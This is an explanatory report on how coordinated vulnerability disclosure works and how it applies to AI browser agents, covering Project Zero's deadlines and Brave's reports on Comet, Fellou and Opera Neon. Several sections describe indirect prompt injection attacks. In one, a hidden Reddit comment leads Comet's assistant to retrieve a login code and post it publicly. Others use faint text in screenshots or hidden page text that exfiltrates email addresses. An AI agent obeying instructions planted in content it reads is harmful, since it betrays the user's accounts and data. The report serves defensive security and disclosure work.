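# How AI companies find and report security flaws in each other's agents

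## How software flaws are reported and what AI agents change

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way to handle a security flaw that an outsider finds in a company's product. The outsider (the reporter) privately tells the company (the vendor), which gets time to fix the flaw before the details become public. The practice developed for ordinary software, but since 2025 companies have also applied it to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can take actions as well as answer questions. In some of these cases, the reporter was a company building a competing agent.

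In 2025 Brave, which makes a web browser, was developing an assistant that could browse the web on a user's behalf. For comparison, its staff examined other companies' versions, including the one in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave report that text on a web page could take control of Comet's assistant. They told Perplexity, tested the fix and published in August 2025. This was a rival audit, a search for flaws by a company that sells a competing product. The procedure comes almost unchanged from ordinary software.

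### A routine report, from discovery to write-up

Suppose a small firm runs an invoicing program on its own server. A researcher who uses the program notices that changing a number in the page's address brings up someone else's invoice. The program checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs.

What the researcher may do next depends on the vendor's published disclosure policy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes what such a policy should contain in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and national bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The policy should list the tests the vendor allows and the ones it forbids, such as copying or deleting data, and limit researchers to the minimum needed to confirm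 a flaw. Here that means opening one invoice, ideally from the researcher's own second account, and stopping. Researchers have faced legal threats for this sort of work, so the policy should also offer "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against someone who follows the rules in good faith.

The researcher then reports the flaw to the vendor privately. A good report has a summary, an estimate of the harm and a proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that the flaw is real. CISA recommends a separate channel for these reports, because customer support staff overlook them or leak them by accident. It also suggests the vendor reply within a set time, such as two or three business days.

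The next step is triage, in which the vendor's security staff decide whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and how soon the developers must deal with it. A common measure of severity is the CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above counted as critical. AhnLab's *Vulnerability Trend Report for Q2 2026* lists 2,317 of that quarter's 20,701 newly catalogued flaws as critical, or about one in nine.

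The developers write the fix, in this case by adding the missing check. CISA tells vendors to look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the product and to share the fix with the researcher, who can retest the product to confirm that the fix works. For the invoicing program, the retest takes a minute. The researcher requests the same invoice again and sees whether the program still shows it.

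Once the vendor has confirmed the flaw and dealt with it, the flaw gets a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue with one record for each known vulnerability, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same problem. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers and publish the records. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 of them from 42 countries in 2026. A board supervises the CVE Program and the American non-profit MITRE runs its infrastructure, but the authority that assigns the number is often the vendor itself. CISA encourages this, arguing that vendors know their own products best. As a result, a vendor often has the first say on whether a flaw in its own product enters the catalogue.

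The vendor then publishes a security advisory, a notice that anyone can read for free and without a login. It gives the affected versions, the cause, the severity, the CVE number and the fix. It should also state whether anyone has already exploited the flaw, and credit the researcher if the researcher agrees. Most researchers who care about credit also publish their own account, with more detail on how they found the flaw.

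Until this point, everyone involved has kept the flaw secret. This agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo, and the vendor and reporter usually negotiate its length. CISA is wary of long embargoes because someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime, and each additional party who knows about it could leak it.

A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay for reports of flaws within a stated scope. It gives researchers a reason to look for flaws and a way to report them, but the vendor sets the scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, most of them specific to AI, and noted that Google's programme for AI products defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts only three. CISA also warns about bounty schemes that use non-disclosure agreements to stop researchers from ever publishing.

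The other institution is the coordinator, a third party between reporter and vendor. In the United States, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University does this work. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards each report to the affected vendors and publishes the flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch exists. It shortens the period if attackers are already using the flaw and lengthens it if fixing the flaw requires changing a technical standard. It assigns a CVE number itself if no affected vendor is authorized to assign one, or if an authorized vendor declines to. If a vendor disputes the finding, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement. CERT/CC can decline a case, so reporters cannot count on its help.

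### Publishing at once, or saying nothing

The researcher could have skipped these steps and posted the invoice trick online the same evening. Users would have learned of the danger immediately, but so would anyone who wanted to read other people's invoices, and there would have been no fix to install. CERT/CC argues that announcing a flaw with no sign of exploitation may not serve public safety, and that even a 45-day deadline is hard for a large organisation to meet.

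The vendor may also be tempted to make a silent fix, adding the missing check to the next version without mentioning it in the release notes. CISA tells vendors not to do this. The firm running the program on its own server sees a minor update, has no reason to hurry, and keeps using the old version. This is less of a concern when the service runs on the vendor's own machines, as Comet's agent sessions do on Perplexity's servers, because a repair reaches every user at once. But users whose data the flaw exposed still never hear about it, and neither do other vendors who may have made the same mistake.

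Coordinated disclosure avoids both of these problems, provided the embargo has an end. A vendor that can postpone publication indefinitely can fix the flaw silently or not fix it at all. CERT/CC has found that finders with no responsible way to publish often feel they must go public to make the vendor act. CERT/CC therefore sets a fixed deadline of 45 days, and Google's Project Zero sets one of 90 days.

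### AI agents and indirect prompt injection

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national security agencies wrote together, describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, outside data sources, memory and some means of planning. The model decides what to do and the tools do it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes how this runs as a loop in a browser agent. Software around the model turns the current web page into a form the model can read. The model returns an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a box, and the software carries it out in the browser. The loop then repeats with the resulting page.

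The author of a web page with a bread recipe could add a line, in white letters on a white background, asking any AI system that reads the page to ignore the recipe and write a limerick about ducks. A visitor sees only the recipe and asks the browser's assistant for a summary. The assistant also receives the hidden line and writes the limerick instead.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent obeys them as if its user had given them. The attack is indirect because the attacker never has access to the agent. The content can be a web page, an email, a comment under someone else's post or a file in a code repository.

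Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it reads as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older flaw. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command and which is the data, so the database cannot run what the attacker types. Language models have no such division. Developers can train a model to give priority to some parts of the text, or mark the untrusted parts, and these measures lower the odds of a successful attack. David C doubts that they will ever reduce the odds to zero, and calls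 the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with real powers that an outsider can manipulate into misusing them.

A hidden line that asks an agent for a limerick is harmless, but one that asks for the user's latest email can cause a data breach if the agent has a tool that opens the inbox. The user may not notice. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which an attack generally counted only if it made the agent take a harmful action and left no trace of that action in the agent's final reply. Participants did both 8,648 times. The victim of such an attack often sees nothing to report, so other people have to look for the flaw.

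### Why the same-origin policy does not help

Browsers already have a strong defence, the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. A page's origin is the combination of its scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so the http and https versions of the same address count as different origins. If the user has the bread page open in one tab and their bank in another, a script on the bread page cannot read the bank balance.

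The same-origin policy restricts only automated transfers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that a person who copies a balance from one tab to another does not violate the policy, because they know about the transfer and chose to make it.

A browser treats an agent's requests as the user's own. When a user logs in to a bank, the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user in later requests. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, so the bank's site responds as it would to the customer. The contents of the bank page are added to the agent's interaction history, the running record that the model works from, and remain there when the agent opens a page on another site. If hidden text on that page instructs the agent to enter the user's bank balance in a form, the agent can do so. The same-origin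 policy, which restricts scripts on one site from reading data on another, doesn't prevent this because no script has read anything across origins. Chaikin and Sahib concluded that traditional protections of this kind are "effectively useless" against the attack.

To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues built a set of mostly synthetic test pages and tried five agentic browsers and six language models on them. Data crossed between origins at rates they call "non-trivial", sometimes with no attacker involved. In one of their examples, a page displays part of another site inside a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box. The agent summarises everything it can see, including the other site's data, and writes it into the wrong place.

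They also built a defence, SOPGuard, which labels each piece of data with its origin, keeps the label attached as the agent processes the data, and asks the user before writing anything to a different origin. In the open-source browser BrowserOS, it reduced violations on their test to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time. This is encouraging because the defence requires no change to the model. However, it depends on the user reading the warning before approving, and it addresses only one way to do harm, which is moving data from one site to another. In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve*, text planted on one site steers the agent towards pressing the "yes" button on another site's consent screen. The attacker gains access without the agent copying anything, so a rule about copied data may not cover this attack.

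### Where an agent's flaw may not fit the procedure

The invoicing bug was easier to handle because it happened every time, sat in a few lines of code, and belonged to one vendor. Flaws in AI agents may differ in all three ways, and the cases of 2025 and 2026 test how much those differences matter.

Language models produce their output partly by chance, so an agent that follows a hidden instruction on a page once may ignore it the next time. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that making 25 attempts at each of five attacks, instead of one, raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% on a model from October 2024. A vendor that closes a case after trying the reported attack once and seeing nothing happen may therefore be wrong, as may a reporter who retests once and concludes that the flaw is fixed.

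The fault may also lie in the model, where there is no line of code to correct. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can identify the few that made it follow the instructions on the bread page. The vendor can train the model further, filter what it reads, or limit what its tools may do. If David C is right, these measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so it is unclear what "fixed" should mean in an advisory. But much of any agent is ordinary software. The code that decides which files an agent may open, or when it must ask permission, can have bugs that are patched in the usual way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security practice rather than as a separate discipline. Which part of the agent is at fault has to be decided case by case, and the vendor and reporter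 will not always agree.

Finally, one weakness may affect many vendors at once. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from nine developers. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 test scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones too, but not the reverse. For disclosure, this overlap between vendors matters more than the success rates, which do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. Participants could see the agent's conversation before they wrote their text, which a real attacker usually cannot, and the models date from 2025.

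Ordinary software has shared flaws too, usually because many products contain the same component, and coordinators such as CERT/CC exist partly to handle them. Such coordination is less developed for AI. Longpre and colleagues found that companies receiving a report do not pass it on by default, so someone who finds a flaw in five companies' agents has to file five reports. The forms also differ. One of OpenAI's has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE's database of attacks on AI systems has 53. Many people who discover a way past a model's safeguards post it on social media instead. Even if a finder reports to all five companies, publishing when the first is ready exposes the other four.

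### Who does the looking

An independent researcher reported the invoicing bug. Independent researchers have no contract with the vendor and no competing product to sell. They typically want credit, a bounty or a safer program, and have little leverage beyond the threat to publish.

Perplexity paid the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet before its launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes the work. In April 2025, the auditors showed that a web page could make Comet's assistant hand over a user's email. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits them in the account with helping "identify and close these gaps before launch". A hired auditor gets cooperation and time from the vendor, which is also its customer. Even after the audit, Brave's engineers found another indirect prompt injection in Comet in July 2025.

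Government tests are mostly meant for measurement. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to attack an agent running on one of Anthropic's models, in a simulated office with invented emails and files. The work produced attack success rates and an improved public test, which help buyers compare models and developers see how their own models perform. It did not produce a bug report on a particular product, to be followed by a patch and a retest.

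A company that audits a rival's product does so uninvited and stands to gain if the product looks bad. It also tends to know where to look, because it has just built something similar. Chaikin and Sahib said they wanted a safer web for everyone, including Perplexity's users, and in the same post they told readers about the agent Brave was developing. A company can sincerely want both to make the web safer and to promote its own product. But the vendor has to accept a report from a competitor that could profit from its embarrassment, and the competitor has to keep the flaw private until the fix is ready, even though publishing sooner might win it customers.

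## Google Project Zero and deadlines for rivals

Google has been looking for flaws in its competitors' software since July 2014, when it set up a team called Project Zero. The name alludes to "zero-day" flaws, which attackers can use before the vendor has a fix. Announcing the team, Evans (2014) promised that its researchers would work full time on finding flaws in any software that many people depend on. They would report each flaw only to its vendor, and the report would later become public in a database. According to Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, 26% of the team's reports from 2019 to 2021 went to Microsoft, 23% to Apple and 16% to Google itself. The work mostly concerns operating systems, browsers and phones, but it provides twelve years of public records on how companies respond when a rival finds their flaws.

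### Who decides when to publish

For more than a decade before 2014, Google's researchers let vendors choose when a flaw was made public, according to Project Zero's list of questions and answers (2019, last updated July 2025). Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team also saw growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same flaws.

Project Zero therefore gave vendors 90 days from the report to fix a flaw, after which it published the details even if there was no fix. It wanted vendors to triage reports and to test and release fixes faster. Google (2015) called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice, between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days of ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. Brave gave Perplexity much less time to fix the flaw in Comet.

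### The dispute with Microsoft in January 2015

SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses New Unpatched Windows 8.1 Privilege Escalation Flaw* reports that in October 2014 Project Zero told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows 8.1 that could let an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers. In November Microsoft said it planned a fix for February 2015 and asked for an extension. Google refused, saying the deadline was "fixed for all vendors and bug classes". Microsoft then moved the fix up to 13 January, the date of its regular monthly update. Google would not wait the two extra days, so when the 90-day deadline passed on 11 January, the details became public automatically, along with code demonstrating the attack. Google had published another unfixed Windows 8.1 flaw in late December.

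Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft's Security Response Center, replied in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Betz argued that most customers can't protect themselves until the vendor's update arrives, so early publication mainly helps attackers. Betz wrote that attackers almost never exploit a flaw that stays private until the fix, and exploit flaws more often when someone publishes them first, but gave no figures. Betz also doubted that one timetable could suit both an online service and an old operating system that thousands of other programs depend on. Microsoft's researchers also find flaws in competitors' products, but Betz thought it would be wrong for them to set a competitor a deadline and publish before the fix.

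eWeek's *Google Disclosure of Windows 8.1 Flaw Raises Questions* reports that Ben Hawkes of Project Zero had already defended the December disclosure. Hawkes argued that a deadline gives vendors reasonable time but stops them from hiding a flaw indefinitely, so customers can react and press for a fix. Robert Graham of the firm Errata Security agreed with Google and said some flaws had gone unfixed for years when Microsoft controlled the timing. But Graham also saw an "unfair advantage" for Google, which could meet the same deadline more easily because its automated testing let it release an update within 24 hours, while Microsoft's process was older and slower.

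Google's November refusal to extend the deadline seems to have helped users, since Microsoft then brought its fix forward by a month. The January refusal is harder to defend, because Microsoft had set a date for the fix and publishing two days earlier could not make it arrive sooner. The best argument for refusing is that vendors take a deadline less seriously once they know it can move.

Google gave way on this point in February 2015 and added a grace period. It would delay publication if the vendor scheduled a fix for a specific day within 14 days after the deadline.

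### The current rules

The grace period lasted until 13 November 2026, when Project Zero adopted a policy called "Full X". The team now publishes a flaw's details X days after reporting it to the vendor, regardless of when or whether the vendor fixes it. X is currently 90 and is due to fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. A vendor in Microsoft's position in January 2015 would again see the details published two days before its fix.

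In April 2021, Project Zero also began allowing extra time for users to install fixes. If a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, the team kept the details private for another 30. Vendors had complained that the team published details before most users had installed the patch. In 2020, the team had tried publishing on day 90 even if the fix came early, hoping that vendors would release fixes sooner to give users more time. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast vendors worked. The separate 30 days made it explicit that vendors had to get fixes onto users' devices as well as write them. Willis expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they were still 90 and 30 in 2025.

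*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains why Project Zero dropped the extra month. Attackers can study a patch to work out what it repairs, and language models have made this so fast that the team now assumes an attack can follow almost immediately. Keeping the details private for a month therefore hides little from attackers, and may lead users to think they can wait to update. The team wants vendors to deliver fixes faster, or to protect users some other way in the meantime.

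The table shows when Project Zero publishes under each version of its rules, for a flaw that attackers are not yet using.

| Rules from | If the vendor fixes the flaw on day 47 | If the vendor fixes it on day 100, having given notice |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Soon after the fix | Day 90 |
| February 2015 | Soon after the fix | Day 100 |
| January 2020 | Day 90 | Day 100 |
| April 2021 | Day 77 | Day 120 |
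| 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

With X at 90, a vendor that fixes a flaw quickly gets more secrecy than before. That setting is also close to the rule that failed to speed up fixes in 2020, so most of the new pressure will have to come from the cuts to 60 and 30 days. Vendors told the team that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. They warned that it could also lead vendors to handle Project Zero's reports before more serious ones from other people, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline. The team chose to phase in the cuts.

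If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets seven days. Google says in its company-wide policy that this may be too short to produce a fix but should be long enough for the vendor to warn users and suggest a stopgap, such as turning off a service.

Project Zero can make exceptions when publishing would probably cause very widespread harm and a delay would help prevent it. It has done so five times in 12 years. One exception covered Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that stayed private for 216 days.

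Since July 2025 the team has also announced the existence of each report within about a week of filing it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) introduced this as a trial to reduce the delay between a supplier's fix and its release in other companies' products. For example, phone makers must add a chip company's driver fix to their own updates. If they know about the report, they can ask the chip company for the fix and prepare to ship it. Willis accepted that the announcement could bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products go straight to users. The November 2026 policy keeps the practice.

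The new policy also stops tying the publication date to whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, a question that could be especially awkward for AI agents. Under the old rules, the two sides often exchanged several messages before they agreed on the answer. Silvanovich writes that this was particularly difficult when the code was not public and did not ship directly to users. An agent that runs on its vendor's servers fits that description. Project Zero will still track fixes and tell vendors if a flaw remains.

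### How quickly vendors fix the flaws

Project Zero's longest set of figures under one definition runs from February 2015, when the grace period began, to 29 July 2025. Of 1,927 flaws, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and 238 (12.4%) during the grace period. The other 60 became public with no patch available. The team reports that 96.9% were fixed under deadline, which counts fixes made during the grace period it has since abolished. The figures leave out flaws that vendors declined to fix. Schoen counted 14 of those among 376 reports from 2019 to 2021.

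Schoen also compared vendors over those three years, counting only the flaws they had fixed.

| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |
| Adobe | 19 | 79% | 65 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 90% | 46 |
| Samsung | 10 | 80% | 72 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 109 |
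| All vendors, including others | 346 | 84% | 61 |

The overall average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that individual researchers choose the targets, so a change in targets could look like a change in vendors' behaviour. Vendors may also treat Project Zero's reports as more urgent than other people's because they know the team will publish. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the deadline. Project Zero does say that one unnamed vendor responded to the policy by releasing security updates twice as often.

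Some of the differences between rivals come from how they release updates. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, a fix took an average of 11.6 days to appear in the public code and another 61.1 days to reach users. Google's Chrome averaged 5.3 and 24.6 days. Attackers could therefore read a WebKit fix for about two months, on average, before Safari users could install it.

A 30-day deadline would have been difficult for most of these vendors, since only Linux averaged less than that. It may still be difficult. By 3 November, vendors had closed 57 reports on the 2026 list in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60. But they had a 90-day deadline, and some appear to have become much faster. Microsoft closed the two Windows reports on the list in 8 and 19 days.

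### Whether publishing unfixed flaws helps attackers

Project Zero has long argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. A typical report covers one step of an attack that needs several, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another way in. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

Project Zero acknowledges that some attackers wait for published flaws that take little extra work to exploit, such as mistakes in a product's design or logic. Many prompt injections probably fit this description, because the attack is ordinary text that anyone can copy. Publishing an unfixed flaw in an AI agent may therefore be riskier than publishing a typical Project Zero report, unless the reporter withholds the text of the attack.

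Language models also weaken the argument as it applies to ordinary software, because they make the remaining work easier. Silvanovich argues for shorter deadlines because the same models make attackers more likely to find the flaw themselves during the embargo, so secrecy protects users less than it used to. Whether a 30-day deadline helps users depends on which effect is larger and on how many vendors meet the deadline. Project Zero admits that it cannot know for sure whether an attacker had already found a flaw it reported.

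### What makes the deadlines credible to rivals

A vendor may find a competitor's deadline easier to accept if everyone gets the same one. Project Zero publishes its rules and its list of exceptions. There is also good evidence that Google's own products face the same deadlines. On 3 November 2026 the team listed six unfixed flaws that had passed their deadline, and five were in Google's Pixel phones or Android. Project Zero says Google's product teams normally get no early access to its reports on other companies' software, even when Google uses that software, but outsiders cannot check this. Google also writes the rules, and its researchers choose which products to examine.

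A budget separate from product sales would be another reason to trust the team, but none is documented. Evans promised full-time researchers who could work "without distraction". Evans's post and the team's answers about its policy don't explain who sets the budget.

### Reports on rivals' AI agents

As of 3 November, Project Zero's 2026 list contains no AI agent from a rival. Most entries concern image and audio software, graphics chips and operating systems. Project Zero also works with Google DeepMind on Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for security flaws. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Apple had credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, which is Apple's browser engine rather than an AI agent.

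A closer match comes from elsewhere at Google. *Operating Operator* (Kokatsu, 2025) presented three attacks on Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on people's behalf, and linked to advisories in Google's security-research repository, which is separate from Project Zero's bug tracker. In each attack, a web page gave the agent a small chore that looked like a normal part of browsing, such as closing a pop-up. While doing the chore, the agent could reveal information from another site or end up working inside a fake browser window. Operator had three safeguards against prompt injection and other unwanted actions, including one that checked the screen for hostile instructions. Kokatsu looked for attacks that the safeguards' designers had not anticipated.

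## Brave's reports on Comet, Fellou and Opera Neon

Brave examined several rival agents while building its own, whereas Kokatsu examined only one. Between August and October 2025, Brave published three posts about flaws in rival browsers. Each post gives dates for the report, the publication and any fix. Perplexity's and Opera's accounts don't always agree with Brave's.

### How a Reddit comment gave away a login code

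Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration against Comet started with a Reddit comment. The comment hid instructions for an AI assistant behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When a Comet user opened the page and asked for a summary, the browser sent part of the page to its language model. Comet didn't separate the page's text from the user's request, so the model treated the comment as part of the request.

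Following the instructions in the comment, the assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It then started a new Perplexity login with that address, using a variant of the site's web address to get around the existing login. Perplexity emailed a one-time password to confirm that the person logging in controlled the inbox. Because the user was already logged in to Gmail, the assistant could open the email and read the password. It posted the email address and password as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

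In Brave's demonstration against Comet, the user clicked once and was not asked to approve anything the agent did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, gives Comet the highest autonomy rating of any agent it covers. According to the survey, Comet proceeds on its own once a task has started, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. The survey found no third-party testing of Comet, but Trail of Bits had audited it before launch and did not publish its account until February 2026.

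Chaikin and Sahib recommended four safeguards. The browser should keep the user's request separate from the page's content and treat the content as untrusted. It should check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for. It should get the user's confirmation before doing anything sensitive, such as sending an email. In the Reddit attack, this would have given the user a chance to stop the assistant from posting its reply. Finally, the browser should keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that someone who wants a summary of a Reddit thread doesn't also give the assistant access to their inbox.

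### Perplexity's fixes

Brave's timeline for this flaw, all in 2025, runs as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives Perplexity one week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that Perplexity has patched the flaw |
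| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| After 20 August | Brave finds that Perplexity still hasn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reports it again |

Perplexity produced its first fix in two days, far faster than the 61-day average Schoen found for Project Zero's reports. But that fix had failed by the next day, and the second only seemed to work. Brave set its publication date before it knew whether the second fix had succeeded. Project Zero also sets its dates before it knows whether a fix works, but it gives vendors more than three times as long.

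According to the trade news site PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to find and repair it. Brave's update contradicts this, unless the two companies meant different things by "fixed". The test on 13 August covered the flaw as Brave had reported it, while the update referred to "the kind of attack described here". Perplexity may have been right that the original demonstration no longer worked. But a Comet user who read Perplexity's statement would probably have wrongly concluded that web pages could no longer take control of the assistant.

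Outsiders would find it hard to investigate further, because Chaikin and Sahib do not describe what Perplexity changed and Comet's code is not public. They report their own demonstration but no theft from real users.

The late update matters because Brave had already described the Comet attack, believing it no longer worked, and so exposed a weakness that attackers could still try to use. When Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, it does so knowingly, because the vendor has missed a deadline. Deciding how many retests are needed to avoid Brave's mistake is a problem with every agent.

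### Screenshots in Comet, and Fellou

On 21 October, Chaikin and Sahib described another prompt injection attack on Comet in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. The researchers put instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model with the user's question, and the model followed the instructions. The researchers suspected that Comet used text-recognition software, but they couldn't be sure without seeing the code.

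This attack used the same flaw as the one in July, but the hostile instructions were in an image, where a filter that checks only a page's text would miss them. Perplexity may have blocked the first attack without changing how Comet combined trusted and untrusted text, but the company's account is not included here.

The same post covered Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. Telling Fellou to go to a page was enough to send the page's content to the model, even if the user didn't ask for a summary.

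Brave reported the screenshot flaw on 1 October, gave notice of publication the next day and published 20 days after the report. It had reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August and waited 62 days before publishing. Neither timeline lists a fix or a retest, and the Fellou timeline lists no reply. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, said on the day of publication that it wasn't clear whether either company had dealt with its flaw.

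Brave doesn't say why one vendor got three times as long as the other, and its posts don't set out a standard deadline. Vendors therefore have to wait for Brave to tell them the publication date, whereas they can work out Project Zero's on the day it contacts them.

### The report Opera almost missed

Brave found a similar flaw in Opera Neon, an AI browser that Opera had released only to early testers. Hidden text on a web page could make Neon's assistant open the user's Opera account page, copy the email address and send it to an attacker. Brave reported the flaw on 14 October through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for vendors, and told Opera that it planned to publish on 21 October.

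Three days later, the report's status changed to "Not Applicable". Chaikin and Sahib write in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that Opera closed the report and later told them this had been an accident. Opera wrote on 23 October that "the system" had rejected the report as a placeholder because it lacked detailed written steps for reproducing the attack, so its team never noticed it. Opera also says the report contained a detailed proof of concept, which would be consistent with the lack of written steps if the proof was a video with little text.

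Opera's staff found the rejected report at about 11:30 UTC on 20 October, during a routine manual check. Brave was due to publish the next day. Five hours after finding the report, Opera asked Brave to wait, and Brave agreed. Opera deployed a fix at 22:17, and the researchers confirmed at 03:29 the next morning that their attack no longer worked. Brave published its post on 31 October.

Brave's report got lost in Opera's dedicated reporting channel, the kind that CISA recommends. If nobody had checked the rejected reports that day, Brave would probably have published a flaw that Opera didn't know about. Once someone at Opera had read the report, the company acted faster than any other vendor in Brave's three posts.

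The two companies also differ on how serious the flaw was. Chaikin and Sahib warn that the same method could have extracted card details from a bank's site if the user was logged in. Opera rated the risk as low because of Neon's existing security features, though it didn't name them in its post. It added that its staff could reproduce the attack in only 10% of attempts, and that an attacker would have had to lure the user to a particular page and get them to give the right command.

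The low success rate and the need for a lure are not very reassuring. The command was an ordinary request for a summary, and if a thousand people had made it, a 10% success rate would have meant about a hundred stolen addresses. A better argument for a low rating is that Neon was still in early access, so few people could have been affected. Opera deserves credit for publishing the success rate, which no other vendor in Brave's posts did. When an attack succeeds that rarely, one failed attempt in a retest is weak evidence that the flaw is fixed.

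Opera thanked "a security researcher team" but didn't name Brave. The table compares the four reports.

| Flaw | Reported | Fix | Brave published | Days from report to post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, page text | 25 July | 27 July and by 13 August, later found incomplete | 20 August | 26 |
| Fellou | 20 August | None recorded | 21 October | 62 |
| Comet, screenshots | 1 October | None recorded | 21 October | 20 |
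| Opera Neon | 14 October | 20 October | 31 October | 17 |

### Whether OpenAI took Brave's advice

OpenAI launched its AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025, the day of Brave's second post. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's personal website, says OpenAI "implemented several of [Brave's] security recommendations" in Atlas. The page doesn't list them.

Two safeguards described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) resemble Brave's advice. Users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts, which partly separates agentic browsing from ordinary browsing. The agent would also pause on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, to make sure the user was watching. This involves the user, but watching an action is a weaker safeguard than approving it.

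The timing makes the claim harder to accept, because OpenAI had released an earlier browsing agent in July, before Brave published anything about Comet. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, points out that ChatGPT's existing agent mode offered something similar to Atlas's logged-out mode. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, described the Atlas safeguards in a long public statement, and the parts Willison quotes do not mention Brave. The safeguards resemble Brave's ideas, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI got them from Brave.

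Willison also tried Watch Mode, the feature that was supposed to pause the agent. The agent kept working on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and on an online banking site after Willison switched to another application.

In December 2025 Google announced a "user alignment critic" for Chrome's agent, a second model that checks the agent's actions without being exposed to untrusted web content. This closely matches Brave's second recommendation, but it is difficult to say who influenced whom when several companies arrive at the same defence within months.

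OpenAI kept working on Atlas after the launch. Its December post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), describes using reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker that looks for working exploits so that OpenAI can patch them first. OpenAI also said in the post that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has since deprecated Atlas.

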